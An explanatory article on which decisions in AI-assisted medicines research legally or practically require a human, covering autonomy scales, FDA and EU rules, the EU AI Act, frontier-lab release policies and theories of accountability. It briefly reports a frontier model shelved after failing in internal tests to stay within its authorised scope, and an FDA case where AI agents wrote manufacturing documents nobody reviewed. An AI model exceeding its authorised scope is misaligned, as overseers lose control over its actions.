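# Which decisions in AI-assisted research and development need a human

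## What is a human in the loop, and what are the two reasons for having one?

In AI-assisted research and development, artificial intelligence (AI) does part of the work that scientists and engineers would otherwise do. AI systems now search the literature, propose hypotheses, write code, choose and run experiments, and draft documents for regulators. At some steps, the process still cannot continue until a person has approved, changed or rejected the AI's output. That person is a *human in the loop*.

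An organisation may put a person in the loop for two reasons. The first is that a law, rule or policy requires a person to make the decision, however accurate a machine may be. This is a *reserved decision*. The second is that current AI does the task worse than a qualified person, which is a *capability gap*. Both reasons can apply to the same decision, and they are easy to confuse because the person's work looks the same in either case. Medicines development shows the difference well because its rules are unusually explicit.

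### One project, from question to release

Suppose a company wants a new medicine for an infection that existing antibiotics no longer cure. It must first choose which bacterium to target and which of its weaknesses to attack. AI can read far more papers than any team and list the candidates, but picking the one that deserves years of work is harder. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate science, King (2026) reports that current systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important, and that people largely set the systems' domains, instruments and objectives in advance.

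Hypotheses are easier to generate. King describes Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, and Robin, which combines literature search with data analysis and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. Neither has a fully automated laboratory. Such systems can also invent references or produce plausible hypotheses with no experimental support.

Machines have designed and run experiments in drug discovery for over a decade. Eve, a robotic system from 2015, screened compounds and used each round of results to pick the compounds for the next. King treats it as the forerunner of the *self-driving laboratory*, in which software chooses experiments, robots carry them out and the software receives the results. People define the range of experiments such a laboratory can run. Mistakes there are more serious than mistakes in a text, because a wrong command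 can break an instrument, waste scarce material or endanger someone.

AI can also analyse the data, though King warns that an analysis may be mathematically correct and still answer the wrong question. Somebody then decides that the evidence supports the claim that the compound works. AI can draft the paper. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) rates current systems as strong at search, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validating results, rejecting weak directions and reproducing findings.

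If the claim holds up, the company submits its evidence to regulators, first for permission to test the compound in people and later to sell it. AI can draft and cross-check parts of these documents, but the company is responsible for their accuracy. The factory then makes the medicine in batches, and each batch needs a release decision before it reaches patients. Software can compare the production records and test results with the specification.

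Most of the activity in such a project is execution rather than deciding. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), a proposal for recording what happens inside laboratory instruments, describes a session whose 671 recorded events reduce to 215 cycles of observing, intervening and observing again, all under a single unchanged policy. A script can run thousands of measurements without any new high-level decision, though one such decision can redirect the whole project. So a machine may do nearly all the work in the antibiotic project and still make few of its decisions.

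### In the loop and on the loop

The person's position became more important once AI systems began to take actions as well as answer questions. An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps using tools such as code, web search or laboratory instruments. Suppose an agent in the antibiotic project lists compounds for tomorrow's test. If the robot waits for a chemist to approve the list, she is in the loop. If the robot starts at nine o'clock unless she objects, she is a *human on the loop*, which means the AI proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. She may see the same list on the same screen in both cases, but if she is ill that day, the test runs only in the second case.

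Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on this difference. A human in the loop is someone whose contribution the process needs to produce an effective decision. A human on the loop stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, and can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. An older, influential scale of automation puts the two arrangements on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that this makes a difference in kind look like another small step.

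In project management, a *gate* is a point at which work stops until someone decides whether it may continue. A *sign-off* is a recorded approval by which a named person or body takes responsibility for a decision. Baum and Laux count a person who gives a mandatory sign-off as a human in the loop, however routine the signature, so a chemist who approves every list without reading it still qualifies. Their definition depends only on her causal role. They add that to do any good in that role, she also needs capacity, information and authority.

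A person can be in the loop for some of a system's decisions and on the loop for others. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. For braking, a person can only adjust the settings beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement and class as a form of being on the loop. A chemist who sets the permitted temperatures and solvents before an unattended run is doing the same thing. Saying that a laboratory has a human in the loop therefore means little without specifying the decision.

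Others use the phrase more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three sources: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add "human-in-command" to the other two terms, meaning that people control whether to use a system at all, and how.

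Few teams require human approval at every step. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of working instructions for coding agents and finds that 36 per cent include human approval, mostly for actions that destroy something, touch a live system, spend money or reach the outside world. This shows where developers want a person, but not why. A developer might want one to approve a payment because the agent makes mistakes with money, or because company policy lets only certain staff spend it.

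### The test that separates the two reasons

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) make nearly the same distinction for use inside a company in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They rate every AI system on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. A system's capability limits the permission it can be given but does not determine it. They point out that organisations already require employees to ask before doing some tasks they are fully able to do. Whether anyone can undo an action also matters. An agent that saves changes to a code repository leaves the old version in place, whereas an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant may do something that nobody can reverse.

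Their permission level is a broader concept than a reserved decision, however. The company sets the level based on its own view of risk and accountability, and can raise it at the next review. Company policy also sets some reserved decisions, but others are required by a statute that no company can amend.

The two reasons differ in whether they would still apply if the machine did the task as well as the best qualified person.

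A person would still have to release each medicine batch even if an AI had a perfect record. In the European Union, for instance, the law requires a qualified person to certify every batch. For an ordinary literature summary, somebody checks it against the papers because the AI may have invented a reference or missed a study. If the AI made such mistakes no more often than the best reviewer, the summary would need only the occasional second look that a careful team gives to anyone's work.

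Regulators and an ethics committee must give permission before the first dose in humans, so this decision is also reserved for people. That leaves open whether AI could do the underlying work of judging, from laboratory and animal results, whether a dose is acceptably safe in a person. *AutoResearch AI* finds autonomy less credible where the evidence is heterogeneous, where validation comes late and where claims depend on physical experiments. A first human dose has all three features, so both reasons for having a human in the loop currently apply.

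The literature often fails to separate the two reasons. King lists the respects in which human scientists remain superior, among them tacit experimental understanding, flexibility and moral responsibility. The first two are skills on which a machine could in principle be measured against people, but moral responsibility is not. *AutoResearch AI* likewise lists "accountable scientific sign-off" alongside validation and exception handling among the activities that resist automation. Better systems may well take over validation, but that would not make them accountable.

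### What can change, and how

When a human is in the loop because the AI may not be capable enough, evidence that it performs well can reduce the need for oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on an agent's past performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that the agent gains autonomy by performing well. For literature summaries, this would mean measuring errors and checking less as errors become rare.

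A reserved decision changes only when somebody changes the rule or policy. For example, the European Union's proposed Annex 22 sets requirements for AI within good manufacturing practice (GMP), the quality rules for making medicines. The draft would have barred manufacturers from using generative AI, including large language models, in critical GMP applications. GMP Compliance's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* explains that, for non-critical uses, suitably qualified and trained staff would have to take responsibility for the model's outputs. If the draft had taken effect unchanged, a manufacturer would have had to keep its language model out of critical work even if the model had flawless test results.

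According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a trade news item, respondents to the 2025 consultation supported possible uses of generative AI, and the European Medicines Agency began to reassess the restriction, with a workshop planned for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The draft singled out adaptive or probabilistic models, which suggests that doubts about reliability led to the restriction. In such a case, performance data can persuade regulators to change the rule, but a manufacturer cannot use the data to set the rule aside itself.

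Confusing the two reasons wastes effort. A team that mistakes a reserved decision for a capability gap can run benchmark after benchmark and still need a person's signature. The opposite mistake keeps a specialist checking summaries long after the checks have stopped finding errors. The team may also choose the wrong person, since a capability gap requires someone who is better than the machine at the task, while a reserved decision requires someone with the authority to make it, whether or not they are better at the task.

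### Describing how much a system does alone

Researchers often rate an AI system's independence by level. King proposes six levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on how much people intervene in the scientific process.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations or searches that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
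| 1: task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a data set | Define the task, supply the inputs and interpret the result |
| 2: workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly to select, pass on information or approve |
| 3: closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the operating limits |
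| 4: research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and pursues them across a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the process of discovery |

King insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk. Important discoveries can come from a system at Level 3, and one at Level 5 can turn out work that is unimportant or false. A very capable system may also work under close supervision for safety or legal reasons, which is the same idea as the reserved decision.

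The same level number can mean different things on different scales, so a level should be given with the name of its scale. *AutoResearch AI* uses five levels, L0 to L4, and L3 begins when AI leads the workflow and people no longer routinely verify each consequential step. The survey places today's integrated research pipelines at L2. Level 3 on King's scale, by contrast, is a self-driving laboratory that works on a fixed question, and such laboratories already exist.

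Even on one scale, a single number doesn't show who decides what. Under King's Level 2, people supply "substantial human selection, information transfer or approval". A scientist who picks the hypothesis, a technician who carries results from one program to another and a manager who approves each experiment could all be working with Level 2 systems, but only the manager is there to give permission.

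Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of AI that works through physical instruments, describe autonomy by a profile of four questions instead:

- Who chooses the scientific objective?
- Who chooses the next experiment or measurement?
- Who handles physical execution and recovery from faults?
- Who determines whether the evidence supports the claim?

A system can be more autonomous in some tasks than in others. A scripted platform can prepare and measure samples while people choose the experiments and interpret the results. An optimisation program can choose the experiments while a person does the bench work. Xu and colleagues also mention platforms that move samples and select experiments automatically but depend on an expert to identify the product. In their framework a person or institution always supplies the objective, so it has no equivalent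 of King's Level 5, where the machine chooses the problem. They also ask for an account of the human work before and after a run, such as building the apparatus and confirming results by hand, because a count of unattended hours omits it.

The profile is therefore the better tool for deciding where a person belongs, although it needs two additions for medicines. Its questions end with the scientific claim, so it needs entries for the submission, the first human dose and the batch release. It also needs to include the reason whenever the answer is "a person", because a chemist who identifies the product because the software confuses similar compounds can hand the task over when the software improves, but a qualified person who certifies a batch cannot.

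## Which decisions do laws and safety rules reserve to a person?

In its first years, the antibiotic project need not involve any decision that medicines law reserves to a person. The US good laboratory practice rules, which set quality standards for safety studies that support an application to regulators, do not cover "basic exploratory studies" of whether a substance has any potential use. The company can let software choose the bacterium, rank the compounds and direct the screening, although its own policy or a funder's conditions may require a human signature at these steps.

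That changes once the company tests whether the compound is safe. From then on, three kinds of rule apply. The first requires a natural person (the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company) or a committee of human beings. The second makes an organisation responsible and lets it choose its method. The third is guidance, which recommends a practice but has no legal force of its own. Only the first kind is enough by itself to reserve a decision to a person, so the exact wording of a rule matters.

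### From the animal study to the first human dose

Every safety study in animals needs a study director. The University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance*, a copy of the 1987 text of the regulation (21 CFR part 58), defines the director as "the individual responsible for the overall conduct" of the study. Section 58.33 requires "a scientist or other professional" with suitable education, training and experience, who represents the "single point of study control". The study begins the day the director signs the protocol and ends the day they sign the final report. Section 58.33 had the same wording in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

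The regulation's drafters used "individual" for the study director, a narrower term than "person", which the regulation defines to include partnerships, corporations and government agencies. AI could write the protocol, verify the data and draft the report, but a human would still have to be responsible for the interpretation.

Under the regulation, the quality assurance unit can be any "person or organizational element" other than the study director, provided it is independent of the people running the study. The unit inspects the work, checks that the final report matches the raw data and signs a statement about its inspections. Software could do much of the matching, since the regulation makes the unit responsible but doesn't specify who in it must compare the numbers.

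These posts also exist outside medicines. The US Environmental Protection Agency's laboratory rule describes the study director in the same words, according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. *Organization & Personnel*, a table from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compares both rules with the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which require the study director to approve the study plan.

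Before giving the compound to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Section 312.40 of eCFR's *Part 312—Investigational New Drug Application* bars the company from starting a trial until the application is in effect. An ordinary application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a hold, so the FDA's reviewers are on the loop, in Baum and Laux's terms. For emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, the FDA must first authorise the trial in writing, which puts the reviewers in the loop.

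An ethics committee cannot approve research by staying silent. For an institutional review board (IRB), as US law calls such a committee, eCFR's *Subpart B—Organization and Personnel* requires at least five members from more than one profession, including someone whose main concerns lie outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. eCFR's text on voting requires approval by a majority of the members present at a convened meeting, with at least one non-scientist present. The board may also require changes to the research or reject it.

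An IRB may invite experts to help with a difficult question, but they cannot vote. A board could use an AI system's analysis of toxicology data in much the same way, but could not count it towards its majority. The faster procedure for minor changes to an approved study also needs a human. Federal policy reproduced in Middle Tennessee State University's *Institutional Review Board (Cayuse Era)* allows only the chair, or experienced members whom the chair designates, to carry it out.

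Once the trial begins, an investigator directs the dosing. Part 312 defines the investigator as "an individual who actually conducts a clinical investigation", and if a team does the work, the investigator is its responsible leader. *The Clinical Research Investigator* (2022), an article from ACRP, a professional association for clinical researchers, quotes section 312.53, which requires investigators to be "qualified by training and experience as appropriate experts". The sponsor, by contrast, may be a company, a university or a government agency. It may pass obligations to a contract research organisation, which part 312 also defines as a legal person, but it has no equivalent way to pass them to software.

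The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), covers the same roles. Under it, a qualified physician, or a dentist or other health professional where appropriate, should have overall responsibility for medical decisions about trial participants. It is guidance in the United States, while the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation obliges sponsors and investigators to take appropriate account of it. ICH also defines "investigator" more loosely than the US regulation does. In the version in an ACRP glossary, the term can mean the investigator, the institution or both where local rules require it.

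It is less clear who must review a possible side effect. When a serious and unexpected reaction occurs, the sponsor has to decide quickly whether to report it. In *Human in the Loop, Accountable on the Record*, a consultancy article, Ahmad (2026) explains that the sponsor keeps this responsibility whatever software or contractor it uses, and concludes that medically qualified review remains essential. The sponsor's responsibility alone does not support that conclusion, because it determines only who answers for a wrong decision, not who reads the case. Ahmad's stronger argument is that fully automated decisions are unreliable in most settings today, since these cases often involve complicated medical histories, several cancer drugs at once or missing dates. This is a limitation of current systems that better ones could overcome.

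### From the factory to the patient

In the European Union, a qualified person must certify in a register, before a batch of medicine is released, that it meets the legal requirements and the terms of its marketing authorisation (Directive 2001/83/EC, Article 51). Article 48 requires every manufacturer to have at least one qualified person permanently at its disposal, and Article 49 sets out the degree and practical experience that person needs. Article 52 allows authorities to suspend a qualified person who faces proceedings for neglecting these duties.

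Under Annex 16 to the EU's GMP guide, only a qualified person may certify a batch, but trained staff or third parties may handle most of the matters that must be in order first, from the origin of the ingredients to the investigation of deviations. The qualified person may rely on the company's quality system if there is continuing assurance that it works. Software could therefore do a large share of the checking while a qualified person still decides whether to certify.

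The United States assigns batch release to a department, the quality control unit. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* lets the unit approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products, and any procedure or specification that affects their quality. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the unit to approve production records. eCFR's *§ 211.84 Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures* keeps each lot of incoming materials out of use until the unit releases it.

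eCFR's *§ 210.3 Definitions* lets a firm designate "any person or organizational element" as its quality control unit. Read alone, this definition seems to allow a department in which software makes most of the release decisions and the firm is accountable for them.

Neighbouring sections are more specific about how many people are needed. Section 211.186 requires one person to prepare and sign the master production record, the template for making every batch, and a second person to check and sign it independently. Section 211.103 requires one person to calculate the yield and a second to verify it. Since the FDA amended the rule in 2008, automated equipment can do the calculation, but one person must still verify it.

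In April 2026 the FDA applied section 211.22 to documents written by AI. The previous October, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a homeopathic drug maker in Michigan, had told visiting FDA investigators that it used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records. In its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the agency found that the firm had violated section 211.22(c) by failing to review those documents. The firm had also distributed drugs without validating its manufacturing process. It told the investigators that it did not know the law required validation, because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

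In its warning letter to Purolea, the FDA says that if the firm resumes production and uses AI for such work, an "authorized human representative" of the quality unit must review and clear any AI output. The regulation the FDA is interpreting, Section 211.22, does not contain the word "human". A warning letter gives the agency's view of one firm's violations and cannot amend a regulation, but this one shows manufacturers how the FDA interprets Section 211.22.

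Unlike this letter, earlier FDA warning letters about AI concerned whether an AI system was itself a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this letter as the fourth to mention AI. Another law firm's analysis, DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), notes that the FDA does not prohibit AI from assisting with GMP work.

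However, Purolea is a poor test of the limit. Quality Digest argues that the firm's real problem was its basic quality failures, and that its problems with AI followed from them. The inspection record supports this. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the firm released products without microbiological tests and without reviewing batch records. The case does not settle how the FDA would treat a competent quality unit that checked a sample of its AI-written documents instead of every one. The letter's demand covers "any output or recommendations", which seems to rule out sampling, but no firm appears to have tested this.

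### What an electronic signature records

Most of these approvals now happen on a screen, where an AI agent with the right password could in principle give them. US rules forbid this. eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual, whose identity the organisation has verified, and nobody else may use it. A signature without biometrics needs at least two components, such as an identification code and a password. Companies must also have written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions taken under their signatures.

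A signed record shows the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. A scientist who signs an AI-drafted report as its author therefore accepts something different from a manager who signs to approve its use. Other regulations specify which records need a signature, and part 11 requires that the signature be traceable to a person.

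Electronic signature rules do much more to establish who signed a record than to ensure that the signer read it. Someone who signs several documents in one continuous session must use all the signature components for the first but only one for each of the rest. The signatures can therefore prove who approved fifty batch records in ten minutes, but not that anyone examined them.

### Which rules actually require a human

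| Decision or role | Who holds it | Text | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct and interpretation of an animal safety study | Study director | 21 CFR 58.33 | Requires a human |
| Independent inspection of that study | Quality assurance unit | 21 CFR 58.35 | Makes an organisation responsible |
| Ethical approval of a trial | Institutional review board | 21 CFR part 56 | Requires a human committee |
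| Direction of dosing | Investigator | 21 CFR part 312 | Requires a human |
| Starting and overseeing a trial | Sponsor | 21 CFR part 312 | Makes an organisation responsible |
| Medical decisions about participants | Qualified physician or other health professional | ICH E6(R3) | Guidance, which EU law requires sponsors to consider |
| Certification of an EU batch | Qualified person | Directive 2001/83/EC, Article 51 | Requires a human |
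| Checks before that certification | Qualified person, staff and contractors | GMP Annex 16 | Guidance on applying a binding rule |
| Release of a US batch | Quality control unit | 21 CFR 211.22 | Makes an organisation responsible; the FDA expects human review of AI output |
| Electronic signature on a regulated record | The individual signer | 21 CFR part 11 | Requires a human |

Lawyers' summaries often merge these categories. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) describes review by a qualified human as the legal backstop for AI-generated evidence "across regulatory frameworks". This is sensible advice for a company that files data with the FDA, since the law firm warns that unverified false data may count as a misrepresentation even if nobody intended to deceive. But the duty to submit accurate data falls on the applicant, and whether a human checked the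 data does not by itself determine whether the applicant has met that duty.

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published guiding principles on data governance and model design, which the same article calls "mandatory prerequisites". A company that departs from them may find it harder to convince a reviewer, but doing so does not in itself break the law. The FDA's draft method for judging an AI model's credibility and the EU's draft Annex 22 are also not yet binding.

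Binding rules can have exceptions. Section 312.10 allows a sponsor to ask the FDA to waive a requirement of part 312, and the agency may agree if non-compliance would not pose a "significant and unreasonable risk" to participants. A sponsor with strong evidence about an AI system could use it to argue for a waiver.

### Engineers, aircraft, reactors and dangerous pathogens

In engineering, the role most similar to the qualified person is the professional engineer, whom US states license to seal drawings and reports for work such as public buildings and bridges. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge", which means real control over the work, so sealing an AI-generated design they never examined would breach that duty. But many states exempt engineers who design products inside a manufacturing company, so the antibiotic factory's structural drawings may need a seal even if the design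 of the novel machine inside it does not.

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency allows some outsiders, either individual engineers or authorised units within a manufacturer, to make findings on its behalf. Some of the rules therefore name a person, while others rely on an organisation. In either case, the applicant must certify that its design complies.

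Nuclear regulation goes further by requiring a qualified person to be present. The government must license a power reactor before it runs. The standard conditions of a US licence have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate the controls and required one to stay at them during operation (10 CFR 50.54). Advance approval would not meet that condition. Few rules in medicines development require a person to stay at a post.

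Biosafety review, like IRB review, is done by a committee. The US National Institutes of Health has made funding for recombinant DNA work conditional on review by an institutional biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. These committees decide whether a proposed experiment has adequate containment.

The US government has moved from reviewing the most dangerous research towards prohibiting it. On 20 July 2026 the White House issued a policy that defines two categories of high-risk life sciences research: dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, and international research of concern. Jones Day (2026) reports that the policy restricts federal funding and sets up a compliance framework. According to the policy, stopping all such work would require further legislation, and an interagency group will examine measures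 that could reach privately funded research. Human approval can permit work only where the rules leave that choice open, so a biosafety committee at a federally funded laboratory cannot restore funding that the policy rules out.

### Inventors and authors

Patent law reserves the role of inventor to people, for reasons unrelated to safety. A US patent must name an inventor, whom the Patent Act defines as an individual. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "individual" means a natural person and rejected an application that named an AI system. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023.

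A qualified person can certify a batch that machines made and tested, because the certificate concerns the state of the product. An inventor, however, must have conceived the invention, and a person doesn't become one by signing a form afterwards. If an AI system designed the antibiotic and no human contributed to its conception, the company may have a safe and effective medicine but no valid patent on the molecule. Patent applicants also owe the patent office a duty of candour. Crowell & Moring warn that fabricated references can breach this duty and that a finding of inequitable conduct can make a patent unenforceable.

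Journal policies determine who can be an author of a scientific paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors must also disclose how they used AI. Journals that adopt this advice reserve authorship for people, but no statute requires them to, and an editor could change the policy without new legislation.

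### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, so it applies to little of the research in the antibiotic project. High-risk systems include certain systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The list does not mention drug discovery or the release of medicine batches.

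The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it should be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. Under Article 26 of the Act, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

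These requirements generally don't call for a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with limited exceptions.

Article 2 exempts much research from the Act. It excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system before the system goes on the market or into service, but this second exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. A model built only to predict toxicity in the company's laboratory would fall under the first exemption. A general-purpose chatbot might not, because its developer built it for many purposes, but using it to summarise papers is not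 a high-risk use.

The high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, have also been postponed. Ahmad still gave the original date in July, but Jones Day reports that an amending law entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The European Commission's guidelines on deciding which systems are high-risk, published in draft in May 2026, are not binding. The delay does not affect the qualified person, the ethics committee or any other role created by medicines law.

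### Who signs for a new AI model

AI developers face few comparable rules when they train or release their own models. No US statute creates the role of a qualified person for AI models, and no ethics committee has to vote before a training run. The company's own policy mostly determines who makes the decision.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the decision. Under the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the equivalent decisions. Both policies reserved these decisions to people, but each company can change its own policy.

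Anthropic changed its own safety policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a report by the news outlet Semafor, describes how the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. By contrast, a medicine manufacturer that wanted to avoid batch certification would have to persuade EU legislators to change Article 51.

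Company policy can still stop a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month OpenAI issued a statement on using safety cases before it trains its most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear operators also write safety cases, but they submit theirs to a regulator that can refuse permission.

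Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, contemplates giving the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before developers release them to selected "trusted partners". As Jones Day describes it, the order provides for early access and collaboration, but not a power to approve or reject models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which makes the organisation responsible but lets it decide who signs. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits, which can establish that a company skipped its own release review but do not by themselves transfer the release decision to anyone outside the company.

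## Why keep a person answerable if the machine is more accurate?

EU law requires a qualified person to certify every batch of medicine, but this does not show that the rule is good. If an AI system could judge batches of the new antibiotic more accurately than any qualified person, there would have to be a reason other than accuracy to keep a person *answerable*. Someone is answerable for a decision if they have to explain it and may face consequences for it.

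The four main candidate reasons for keeping a person answerable are accountability, value judgement, the danger that one model repeats the same error everywhere, and the danger that a model fails on unfamiliar cases. These reasons do not all support the same arrangement. In the most demanding one, a person approves every output. In a lighter one, a person approves the process, meaning the rules, limits and checks under which the machine then works alone. In the lightest, no individual approves anything, but an organisation is liable for any harm.

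### Accountability

The argument from accountability has two premises:

1. When a serious decision harms someone, somebody should have to explain it and, if they acted badly, face discipline or liability.
2. An AI system cannot be disciplined or held liable.
3. Therefore, a person should be answerable for every serious decision.

The second premise is true of current institutions. An AI system lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, so the law cannot hold it responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) reports that some scholars consider it meaningless to punish something that cannot suffer. It also covers proposals to give AI systems legal responsibility and the opposition to them. Heidari and Mohseni's *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) adds that AI systems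 stake no reputation on their claims. It accepts that this could change, because communities decide who can be held responsible and have changed their minds before.

Accountability may also improve a decision before anyone makes it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers software that AI models write, review and test, argues that people behave differently when they know they will have to justify a deployment.

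But the premises show only that somebody must answer for the decision. That could be the company or the manager who chose the system, as easily as the person who approved its latest output. In some cases it would also be unfair to blame the approver.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not work as specified.

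This division doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that learns from video which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't tell it to do that, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*, because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

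One remedy is for a human expert to check each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias considered this for a program that diagnosed lung cancer from biopsy images, and called it the "trivial solution". It would not work there because the program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist. A medicine factory does have such an expert, the qualified person. But Matthias also held that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast to follow. A system that assesses batches more accurately than the qualified person may well have one of these advantages. If she cannot tell which of its assessments are wrong, signing makes her responsible for errors she cannot control.

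*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the replies to Matthias into three camps. Fatalists think nothing can close the responsibility gap, deflationists think existing institutions can cope with it, and others propose new forms of responsibility. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that people keep control because they decide to start the machine, so a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can be to blame if it kills the wrong person. This shows that the commander helped cause the death, but Matthias holds that responsibility also requires knowledge, and someone who starts a machine may not know what it will do.

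*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reply, which does not depend on control over each action. It describes the leader of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Suppose the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The leader did not see that message, but she wrote the agent's rules, and her role obliged her to protect confidential work. She must therefore answer for whether the rules were adequate and whether she inspected the agent's record and revised the rules.

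The overseer owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this *strict moral answerability*. The organisation must also assign a competent overseer, and the provider must supply a system that someone can oversee. Baum and colleagues conclude that if nobody can oversee the system, the organisation should postpone using it. Their account supports having a person approve the process, since that is where the person has real control.

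### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that the nearest operator often takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

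On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to the pilots, who stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they mainly monitored the systems. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but news reports focused on the crew.

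Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features, which would probably have stopped it, were off in autonomous mode. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Operators do not always take the blame when a machine fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits that followed were against its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the software.

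Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but the same mismatch can occur in law. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that a person may be fully liable for an outcome they contributed very little to.

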